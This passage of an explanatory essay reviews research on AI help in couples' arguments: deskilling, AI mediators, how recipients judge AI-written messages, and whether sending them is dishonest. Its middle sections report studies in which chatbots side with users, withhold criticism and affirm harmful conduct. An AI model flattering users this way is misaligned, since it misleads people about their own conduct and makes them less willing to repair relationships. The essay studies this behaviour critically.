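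Other research, none of it about arguing, has found that AI help can weaken skills. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They chose to ask, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later scores. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies in several fields in which people who practised with unrestricted AI help scored lower on later tests than those who practised without it.

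The difference may be that people can reuse a well-written complaint as a model for another, whereas the answer to one logic puzzle is little help with the next. If so, people would probably learn more by comparing the AI's wording with their own before writing the message than by sending whatever it produces. This explanation fits Wan and Hwang's interviews, in which some people used AI less once they had learned from it. To test it, researchers would still need to watch the same people argue without AI some time later.

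Of these studies of AI help, only SpeakSoftly followed real couples through their own quarrels for as long as four weeks, and that phase had only seven couples. None of the studies followed couples for months, which Chan and colleagues say is needed to find out whether the changes last.

### Private help or a shared mediator?

*Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* (Jung and Park, 2025) borrows three arrangements from couples therapy. One person can use an AI system alone, both partners can use the same system separately, or they can talk to it together.

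People who use AI alone can be angry or foolish without an audience. They can also back down without embarrassment, because their partner never sees the insult they deleted. The drawback is that the AI gets only one side of the argument, which can distort its advice.

SpeakSoftly is closest to the second arrangement. Both partners agree to use it and it reads what both write, but it advises each of them privately. This makes it harder for either partner to use the advice as proof of being right. But if the model mistakes Ben's silence for guilt when it advises Nora, he can't correct it.

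Gazit (2025), in *AI as a Group Mediator*, proposes a three-way chat in which a language model helps two people talk. If Nora has written 20 messages and Ben only two, the model might ask Ben for his view. It could also draw on a record of earlier quarrels. Gazit warns that this record might revive painful events, and that the system could be biased, make things up or leave the couple less able to manage on their own. A mistake could do more damage in a shared chat than in a private one, because a partner might keep repeating it for weeks.

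Gazit's paper is conceptual and presents no trial. Jung and Park searched eight databases and found only 12 studies that fit their review of conversational agents for couples. The agents included a chatbot for divorce negotiations and one meant to reduce phone use when couples are together. Most of the studies emphasized users' positive comments. Neither paper shows whether couples do better with a shared mediator or with private help. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning couples to one or the other, then asking both partners months later whether they had dealt with the original complaint.

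Agreeing to share a mediator also means less if one partner is afraid of the other. A frightened woman might accept because refusing would cause trouble, then hold back her honest views because her partner can read the chat. Shaikh and colleagues warn that conflict training assumes both people act in good faith, and that in a dangerous conflict it may be better to seek support or leave the conversation.

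## What happens when the AI takes the writer's side?

People whose chatbot approves of what they did in a quarrel tend to feel surer that they were right, and less willing to apologize, than people whose chatbot disapproves. The difference is large in imagined quarrels and fairly small in real ones. It is less clear whether approval does more harm than a neutral answer.

### How help with a message becomes a verdict

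Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to help him answer Nora's angry text about the $4,000 he lent his brother. He types that his wife is furious because he helped his brother through a bad month, which makes the loan sound generous and leaves out that he kept it secret. The chatbot replies that it's natural to want to support family, then drafts "I'm sorry this has upset you. I love you, and I was only trying to help." Ben didn't ask who was right, but the chatbot has sided with him and written the draft on that basis. Nora could get the same kind of support if she gave a chatbot her own account.

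Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying how AI sides with users after learning that undergraduates were using it to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that AI sometimes misled people because it "tends to take your side, no matter what".

The models' approval can be hard to spot because it is rarely explicit. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether they were wrong for pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's response was that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

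### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers with human judges. The researchers began with about 3,000 requests for advice that Reddit users or newspaper-style columnists had already answered. Most answers, human and AI, took no clear position on what the advice-seeker had done or planned, and the researchers left them out of this comparison. Of the remaining answers, 39% of the human ones approved, while the models' average was about 87%, more than twice as high. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is also a gap in percentage points.

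A second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault. The forum had ruled against the person posting in every case, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. A third test used statements describing harmful behaviour, such as lying or forging a signature. When the models took a clear position, they approved of the behaviour 47% of the time.

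The 51% figure could reflect leniency toward everyone as well as flattery of the user. The researchers chose only posts that the forum had ruled against, so the human approval rate was 0% by design, and every disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, though they got similar results using paid online workers as judges.

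*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked for comments on the "narrator", as if the story were about someone else, then sent the same post as the user's own message. When a model had criticized the narrator, it withheld that criticism from the user in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Models rarely criticized the user after sparing the narrator. Part of the gap may exist because only the first version included a request to evaluate anyone.

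Most of the models held back more when they had information about the user's mood, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. They often avoided giving an opinion instead of agreeing outright. People who want help with a message after a fight are often upset, so they may be even less likely to hear that they were unfair.

### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four family disputes from the forum. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife miscarried. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

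In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Each person then discussed the conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Both versions were polite and empathic.

Afterward, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got approval and people who got disapproval.

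| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The tone and the label made no significant difference to either rating. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but the reply didn't influence them more. Asking a chatbot to sound less friendly is therefore unlikely to help if it still approves of everything the user did.

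The live chats are the closest to how people use AI, and they produced the smallest effect. People who got approval rated themselves a little over 5 for being right in all three experiments. Those who got disapproval rated themselves about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes, but just over 4 when the conflict was their own. They may have been harder to convince that they were wrong because they knew much more about the conflict than the chatbot did. The real conflicts were also fairly mild, and the researchers had looked for ones in which either side could have a point.

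Approval may influence users partly because an approving chatbot rarely brings up the other person's perspective. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, an earlier version under the same title, reports that fewer than 10% of the approving chatbot's replies suggested considering how the other person might see things, while the disapproving chatbot suggested it much more often. This explanation is plausible, but the approving chatbot's instruction to defend the user probably made such suggestions less likely.

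People also liked the approving replies more. In the live chats, they trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. About as many people described the approving chatbot as objective without being asked (7%) as did so for the disapproving one (8%).

Cheng and colleagues think these preferences help explain why models flatter users, since companies train the models partly on what people rate highly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines sycophancy at different stages of training and questions that explanation.

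### What people wrote afterward

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. This is more direct evidence about personal messages than the ratings are, because it comes from what people wrote.

However, the instructions in the 2025 preprint asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong". Few people would begin a text to a sister-in-law that way. In a real message, someone who has just been told they did nothing wrong might still apologize to keep the peace.

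Participants also wrote these messages themselves. In the live chats, the researchers told both chatbots not to suggest any message or action unless the user asked about one. So the experiments don't show what happens when a chatbot both approves of someone's behaviour and drafts their message. Such a chatbot might leave out an apology the sender would have made, or add one the sender doesn't mean.

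### Compared with what?

The 28%, 21% and 10% figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received a neutral reply, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an approving AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Blame and willingness to apologize are different outcomes, so this doesn't contradict the earlier study. But it gives reason to doubt that one conversation with an approving AI does much more harm than one with a neutral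 AI.

Being less willing to apologize is a problem only if an apology is due. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot condemned people's actions whatever they had done. A woman whose partner blames her for everything might be better off feeling surer of herself and apologizing less.

*In defense of social friction* (Perry, 2026), a commentary that Science published alongside the study, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements. A later letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, was more critical. Meng agreed that training on users' preferences would predictably produce sycophancy, but questioned the study's method. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter too.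 Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human comparison is perfect. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many people treat AI as a neutral outsider. They called it an open question whether people closer to the advice-seeker would agree with the AI more or less often.

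The alternative to a chatbot is often a loyal friend, who may also take sides, as Wan and Hwang's interviewees complained. A chatbot that takes sides may be no worse, except that people may discount a best friend's support because they know the friend is loyal. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

### Does the effect last?

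Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions once, right after the reply or chat. They didn't check whether anyone later apologized to a partner or sibling, and some of the conflicts may already have been settled.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults either to a group without AI or to one that regularly discussed personal topics with an approving, neutral or challenging AI. After three weeks, people with the approving AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with others. The conversations covered work and habits as well as relationships, so the result isn't specifically about quarrels.

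Another of their experiments, with 592 people, is more relevant to the worry that AI help lets people avoid a difficult conversation. After one chat with the approving AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked about their problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to feel understood by a friend, partner or relative. Both effects were small, and weaker when people had a romantic partner in mind. If this applies to quarrels, Ben might feel he has dealt with the loan when he has only discussed it with a chatbot.

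Some people would probably choose the approving AI even if they had alternatives. When 500 people tried all three kinds without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the approving one. They usually said it understood them and made conversation easy, while people who preferred the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice.

### How newer models do

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models than Cheng and colleagues did, in April and May 2026. Their clearest test used 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once from the other side. The model had to say whether the person telling the story was at fault. If it cleared both, it was probably responding to who was speaking. This is a fairer measure than the 51% figure, although forcing a yes-or-no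 answer leaves no room to say that nobody did anything wrong.

| Model | Cleared both sides, in the consumer app | Cleared both sides, through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Most people use a model through its app, but researchers usually test models through the developer interface, which lets software send questions automatically. Such tests would understate how sycophantic three of the four models are for ordinary users, with DeepSeek the exception. Klem and Peters suspect that companies' hidden instructions for their apps encourage warmth and therefore more approval, but their study couldn't establish the cause.

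They also measured how often models accepted the user's description of events without challenging it. In the app, ChatGPT did so in 93% of cases and the others in about 60%. These figures are probably too high, because another AI model scored the answers and found this behaviour much more often than human raters did in a sample.

These results date quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. The wording of prompts also matters. *SyPS* (2026) suggests that tests with a single neutral prompt may understate the problem, because real users often sound confident or upset, or ask for reassurance.

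Users can try a version of the two-sided test themselves. Nora could start a new chat, describe the quarrel as Ben would, and see whether the chatbot supports him too. If it does, its support for her is little evidence that she is right. Doing this might also make her consider how Ben sees the loan. *GenAI As A Romantic Relationship Advisor* (Schaetzle and Buxmann, 2026) similarly recommends asking for several perspectives. It draws on interviews with AI experts, psychologists and people who had sought relationship advice from AI.

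Describing the quarrel as one between strangers might also get a franker answer, but not necessarily a correct one. When Li, Menon and colleagues asked about the "narrator", Claude found fault with the narrator in 94% of the posts and Alibaba's Qwen did so in 58% of the same posts, though neither model had the other person's account.

### A gentler message from a surer sender

An AI system can soften a message while making its sender less willing to give way. Ben's draft, "I'm sorry this has upset you", is much kinder than anything he might have typed in anger. But he is apologizing for Nora's feelings, not for hiding the loan, and the chatbot has just given him a reason to think he did nothing wrong. If Nora objects, he may feel he has already been generous. He might even show her the chatbot's opinion as proof. SpeakSoftly's designers tried to prevent this kind of contest by keeping each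 partner's advice private.

Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly people felt they were right and whether they apologized in their messages, but don't report whether the messages became warmer or colder. Chen and Chen measured the tone of AI-polished messages, but they used existing texts, so they couldn't ask the writers how sure they were.

Röttger and colleagues came closer to measuring both, because their readers rated AI-assisted writers as friendlier but also more confident. But the texts were about politics, and the ratings describe how confident the writers seemed, not how sure they felt. If the same happens in quarrels, Nora could learn little from Ben's friendly tone about whether he has reconsidered. She would learn more from whether he mentions hiding the loan from her for two months.

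## Do people trust a sender less when AI wrote the message?

People think much less of a sender once they know that AI wrote a personal message, especially an apology or a thank-you. But they rarely suspect AI unless something prompts them to, so many senders probably go undetected. Both findings come mainly from people who judged a single message from a stranger or an imagined friend, with far less information than a spouse would have.

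The disclosure penalty is the drop in a recipient's opinion of a sender when the recipient learns that AI wrote or helped write the message. In most experiments, the researchers reveal the use of AI. Senders who admit it themselves can also explain why they used AI, and may get a different reaction.

### Most people don't suspect AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for an office job, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had drafted all four emails, but the researchers randomly varied what they told participants about who wrote them. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, friendliness and intelligence. In the table, zero is the average rating from everyone who read the same email.

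| What the researchers said about the email | Average opinion of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot could have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who believed Alex wrote the email had a higher opinion of Alex than people who knew a chatbot wrote it. The difference between the two groups' average scores was 1.69 times the typical spread of scores within a group, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group rated Alex higher than about 95% of the second group did.

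People who heard nothing about authorship liked Alex as much as those who heard that Alex wrote every word. Among people who knew that either Alex or a chatbot could have written the email, Alex's score fell about a fifth of the way from the human-written score to the AI-written score. Zhu and Molnar treat this score as an average of the other two, weighted by how likely people thought each author was. On that assumption, people saw roughly a one-in-five chance that a chatbot wrote the email.

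The researchers consider this naive, because 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the past two weeks. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who used a chatbot for one message in that time probably wrote dozens of others without it, and editing a message is different from generating all of it. One in five may be a reasonable guess for a single email. The people who were told nothing made no allowance for AI at all, which is harder to defend.

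In a second experiment seven months later, 654 other adults read messages that included a dating profile and texts apologizing for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same as in the first. People who often used AI to write were no more likely to suspect that others did. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalized its use slightly less when they knew about it.

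People may be less likely to suspect AI use by those close to them. Participants in the first experiment guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. If these participants are typical, Nora is more likely to suspect that AI helped write a stranger's apology than Ben's. People who suspect AI use without knowing of it may also think less of the sender, as Hohenstein and colleagues found in live chats with suggested replies.

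### Why knowing hurts

In the second experiment, participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew that AI wrote the message rated all three lower. Differences in the ratings of mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, so general annoyance at the use of AI could have lowered them together.

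Effort matters partly because it is evidence of sincerity. Someone who wasn't sorry would seldom spend an hour writing an apology, but anyone can get one from a chatbot in seconds. Wolfe and colleagues call this problem Empathy Fog.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of information in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In their first experiment, 119 people imagined that they and a friend called John had organized a neighbourhood event that others harshly criticized. John then sent them a message that either apologized or blamed them. Some messages carried a label saying AI had helped write parts of them.

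Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. For example, ratings of 6 and 2 give 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, which means the participant thought a warm person was more likely to write this way. Ratings of 5 and 5 give 0.5, which means the participant thought both were equally likely to.

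Apologies averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so on average people didn't see a labelled apology as a sign that John was either warm or cold. The average for messages of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but that change could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. This time some of the messages thanked the participant or bragged.

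| John's message | Warmth without AI label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |

Judging from the paper's figures, the AI label made John seem less warm by about 1.3 standard deviations when he apologized and 0.9 when he thanked someone. He seemed slightly warmer when he blamed someone or bragged, but those differences were not statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI use weakens whatever impression the message would have given, good or bad, rather than making the sender look bad in itself.

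The evidence for the good half of this claim is stronger. Even without the label, people who read the blaming or bragging messages rated John about 4, the middle of the scale. These messages, written by GPT-4, may have been too mild to make him seem very cold, which would leave little coldness for the label to reduce, so a cruel message would be a better test.

If the conclusion is right, an AI label would hurt Ben's apology more than Nora's complaint. Ben would still learn from her message that she knows about the $4,000 and wants a say in future loans, though he might be less sure how angry she is. His apology is mainly evidence that he is sorry, and the label would make that evidence less convincing.

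People can think less of a sender without assuming bad motives. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, about half of the reasons people gave were that he needed help finding the right words. Few mentioned laziness or a lack of regard for the recipient. Some people in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment called Alex lazy and insincere, but Alex had let the chatbot write everything.

Effort can also show how much the sender cares about the occasion. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) with 3,935 British participants. The participants judged people who had used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to love letters. For personal messages, they saw AI users as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the users finished the task themselves, gave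 good reasons and were honest about using AI. Participants also thought less of the work.

*Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, by Collins, mentions a newlywed who posted on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover that ChatGPT had written her husband's vows. She presumably wanted him to have thought about what he was promising, even if the vows described their relationship well.

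### Is help from a person any better?

People sought help with difficult letters long before chatbots, so some of the penalty may be for getting any help. Liu, Kang and Wei examined this in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023). They drew partly on equity theory, which holds that people care whether both partners contribute fairly to a relationship. They predicted that when someone used AI to keep up a relationship, the other person would see less effort, feel less satisfied and be less certain about the relationship.

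Liu's 2023 study at Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between help from another person and help from AI on any of these measures. Participants also didn't see human help as more appropriate. This doesn't prove that the two are equally harmful, but it suggests that people object to a friend handing over the effort, whether to a person or to AI.

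The same researchers found something similar in *What if I Use Help for This?* (Wei, Kang and Liu, 2023), which asked 114 US adults about specific favours. Each person considered three of 25 things that close friends do for each other. They rated how inappropriate and bothersome it would be if the friend used AI, and if the friend got help from an online community such as Reddit. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.02 for AI and 3.78 for an online community. People who objected more to one usually objected more to the other (a correlation of 0.81).

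However, Reddit users are strangers. If Ben asks his sister to read his apology, she may know Nora and tell him he left out the secrecy. Nora might be glad he asked, or mortified that his sister now knows about the quarrel. Asking a chatbot instead can at least spare Nora that embarrassment.

### Which messages suffer most

The table gives some of the ratings from the friendship survey. Higher numbers mean stronger objections.

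| What the friend does | Objection to help from people online | Objection to help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Gives advice on travel plans | 3.12 | 3.88 |
| Writes a letter of gratitude | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Writes about their feelings for the friendship | 4.78 | 4.84 |
| Gives advice on resolving a conflict | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
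| Writes supportive messages in a time of need | 4.53 | 5.34 |

People objected more to help with activities they thought called for sincere effort or depended on personal feelings and judgement. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the general pattern makes sense, since a message of support is valuable partly because a friend took the trouble to write it, while a recommended article is just as interesting whoever found it.

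The rating for gratitude letters is surprisingly mild, given how much worse John's thanks came across with an AI label. People may be more tolerant when they are asked about AI help in general than when they read a particular message. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) found a similar gap. Participants said that learning someone had used AI to help write a text wouldn't make them view it more negatively, yet those who read a fully AI-written text trusted its sender much less. Part of this gap may arise because participants were asked only about AI help, not about texts written entirely by AI.

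Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of writing more directly in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. In their study, 261 people in Japan read several texts, all written by AI, and rated each author. The researchers then claimed that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, and highlighted those sentences before participants rated the author again.

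AI use lowered readers' ratings of the writer's likability and trustworthiness more for messages meant to keep up a friendship, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual texts, such as an encyclopedia entry. On a seven-point scale, likability fell by about half a point more and trustworthiness by about a third of a point more. Perceived competence, however, fell less for the friendly messages.

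Participants rated the same author again right after an announcement about AI, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. The differences between kinds of writing are therefore more informative than the overall drop, because the procedure was the same for each kind.

Condolences seem to resemble apologies. Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study of emails in which people sending condolences seemed less warm when AI had helped. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes research on messages from companies. The backlash against AI was strongest when people expected personal effort, for example from a boss expressing sympathy after a tragedy. Employees may already doubt a boss's sympathy, so the effect could be different between friends.

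There is less evidence about everyday logistics. Nobody in these studies judged a text about who is collecting the children, but the British participants were much less critical of people who used AI to organize a schedule or write a recipe. Logistical messages mainly need to be correct, but couples often mix logistics with feelings. For example, "I'll collect them again, since you're busy" tells a partner who is collecting the children, and may also be a complaint.

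### Correcting a sentence or writing the whole thing

Using AI to fix a few errors seems to do less harm than using it to generate a message. Zhu and Molnar describe Glikson and Asscher's 2023 study of apologies at work. When the sender had used AI, people found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. These effects were smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

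Sahebi and colleagues tested larger amounts of help by showing 547 people a work email or social media post in favour of remote work. They told participants that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to help refine and present their thoughts, or had let AI write all of it. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the email's sender was 5.53, 5.38 and 4.11 respectively, and the first two figures don't differ significantly. For the social media post, trust was 5.59, 4.80 and 4.15, so even partial help reduced it. People may expect a post to sound more like its author than a work email does. Neither is much like a message to a spouse.

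Comments from the Japanese participants support this distinction. Most of those who called AI an appropriate aid had read that it wrote less than half of the text. Three-quarters of the complaints about laziness or lack of effort came from people who had read that it wrote at least half.

Apologies may be an exception. One participant said of an apology letter that was supposedly only 10% AI, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". John's apology also seemed much less warm to readers, although the label mentioned only "parts" of the message. Perhaps they wondered whether those parts included the actual apology.

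In real life, recipients seldom know how much the AI did. Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people assumed that news headlines labelled as AI-generated had no human oversight. If Ben says only that he used ChatGPT, Nora might likewise assume that he pasted in her message and sent whatever came back, even if he wrote four drafts himself and asked it to check his spelling.

These experiments also tested AI help with wording, not AI advice. They don't show how Nora would react if Ben had asked a chatbot whether he owed her an apology, then written one himself. She might like what he wrote and still wonder whether he would have apologized if the chatbot hadn't told him to.

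### What years together might change

A stranger has only one message to judge Alex by. Nora has known Ben for years, so an AI-written apology should change her opinion of his character much less. If he looked after her through a long illness, she won't decide he is cold because of one text. But she can't tell from those years whether he regrets hiding the loan. In a long marriage, using AI may therefore lower trust in the message more than trust in the sender.

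People who had never met John guessed that he needed help because he struggled to find the right words. A wife may know that her husband is dyslexic, is writing in his second language, or freezes whenever he has to write about his feelings. Unlike the participants in these experiments, she can also ask him about the message and watch his face while he answers.

On the other hand, a partner has more to lose. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examines accounts of people using AI in romantic communication. In some, recipients who discovered the AI use came to see the entire earlier exchange as inauthentic. One advice columnist, answering a reader whose boyfriend had used ChatGPT for romantic texts, asked, "How much of him is actually in these messages?" A couple married for 20 years still have plenty of messages from before ChatGPT existed, but a couple who met last year might doubt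 everything they have written to each other.

Some partners who heard about the AI use from the sender were reassured that the sender had worked to get the message right, while others felt betrayed. Their reaction seemed to depend on whether they saw using AI as a sign of care or as handing off something the sender should have said personally. Kelly, the interviewee whose mother had turned to a chatbot, evidently saw it as care. But people who publish such stories or write to a columnist probably have stronger feelings than most, so we can't tell from these accounts how common each reaction is.

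Researchers could measure the effect of a shared history by asking people to read the same AI-labelled apology as if it came from their own partner or from a stranger. But first impressions of Alex can't show whether a penalty lasts. Even better, researchers could study apologies that partners had really sent each other, with both people's consent, and ask the recipients a month later whether they had forgiven the sender.

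### Are people getting used to it?

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with AI makes people more tolerant of its use. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports on two studies of 1,242 adults in total in Britain and the United States, in which people more familiar with AI found its use in communication more acceptable. The Japanese participants who knew more about AI also penalized authors less for using it, and sometimes thought better of them.

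However, people who like AI may be more likely to learn about it, so using it more might not make a sceptic more forgiving. The data from Britain and the United States are from 2021 and 2022 and cover tools that alter voices and video as well as text. Zhu and Molnar found a penalty in both of their experiments, but the experiments were only seven months apart and used different messages. To find out whether the penalty is shrinking, researchers would have to repeat an experiment with the same messages over several years.

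Wider use could also make recipients more suspicious, which would hurt people who write without AI. Zhu and Molnar's formula for uncertain authorship gives a rough estimate of the harm. If recipients came to believe that a chatbot wrote half of all such emails, their opinion of Alex would be halfway between 0.39 and −0.94, or about −0.28, even if Alex had written every word. Greater acceptance of AI would reduce the harm by raising the lower figure.

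Some of the dating app users Ante interviewed had already become suspicious of their matches in general. If that suspicion spreads to couples, a husband who spends an hour writing an apology may need to show that he did. Zhu and Molnar note that a handwritten apology is more convincing than a text because it takes more effort, although anyone can copy a chatbot's words by hand.

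## Is it dishonest to send a partner words that an AI wrote?

Sending a partner words that an AI wrote isn't dishonest if the message is true, the sender means it, and the partner has no false belief about who wrote it that would matter to them. Sending an AI-written apology or love letter without saying so usually misleads the partner, because most people assume the sender wrote it. Philosophers disagree about whether admitting the AI's help is enough to correct this.

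### Three things a message can claim

Suppose Ben texts Nora, "I hid the loan from you. It was the only time, and I'm ashamed." Nora may conclude that his account is true, that he feels ashamed, and that he wrote the message himself. Any one of these conclusions can be false while the other two are true.

| What happened | Are the facts right? | Does he feel it? | Did he find the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
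| A chatbot wrote the text. This was the only secret loan, and Ben is ashamed. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben wrote it. This was the only secret loan, but he just wants the argument to stop. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben wrote it and is ashamed, but he has made another secret loan. | No | Yes | Yes |

Nora has more reason to complain in the second and third cases, even though Ben wrote those texts without AI. She is entitled to rely on the facts and the feeling because Ben states both.

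Ben doesn't say that he came up with the words himself, so whether he implies it depends on what he and Nora both assume. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, people who were told nothing about authorship judged the sender as if they had written every word. Ben can expect Nora to do the same. If he also knows that she would care, he misleads her by staying silent, because he lets her believe something false that benefits him. Telling her he wrote it when she asks would be worse, because it would be a lie. If the text were about who is collecting the children, she could make the same mistake without losing anything.

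### The case for borrowed words

Some people think an AI-written message is honest as long as the sender feels what it says. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, by the McGill University researchers Skyler Wang and Isabella Luppi, describes a Reddit user who knew they were sorry but kept sounding defensive. Another user compared AI help to choosing a nice greeting card. Traditional wedding vows are a better comparison, because couples repeat words that somebody else wrote centuries ago and people don't think they are lying.

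This view is most convincing when a person's difficulty with words hides what they feel. A man with dyslexia may spend an hour on an apology that still looks careless, and help with the wording would give his wife a truer idea of how sorry he is. Pursuit's *Don’t let AI give your eulogy* argues against using AI for eulogies and vows, but accepts that it can be "a lifeline" for people with dyslexia or those writing in a second language.

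One weakness of the comparison with greeting cards is that everyone knows the sender didn't write the card. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026) reports five experiments on how people feel about sending words they didn't write. In the experiments, which Hass and two colleagues describe in PsyPost, hundreds of people imagined sending loved ones messages such as birthday cards, love letters and emails of appreciation. They felt guiltier if AI had written the message than if they had written it themselves, but felt no guilt about a card with a printed message. They felt as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message as when AI had.

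People felt less guilty when the recipient was an acquaintance or the message was never delivered. Both results fit the researchers' explanation that the guilt comes from dishonesty, since an undelivered message deceives nobody and an acquaintance expects less. Hass found that experienced AI users felt no less guilty than people who had never tried AI, according to ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026).

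These experiments measured how guilty people imagined they would feel, and people can feel guilty without having wronged anyone. Still, the results suggest that the comparison with greeting cards is a good argument for using AI openly but not for hiding it. The same goes for the comparison with help from friends. Few people object if a friend listens and offers advice, but having a friend secretly write the whole letter is ghostwriting.

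### When a partner has to do it personally

The opposing view is that finding the words yourself is part of apologizing or declaring love. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia. During an argument, Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, checks the replies it writes and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could, and the argument ends.

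Many people would feel that Jamie has done something wrong, and Battisti considers three possible reasons before offering another:

- **Jamie hid it.** But Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had admitted using ChatGPT.
- **Jamie made too little effort.** But some people settle quarrels easily, and nobody blames them for it.
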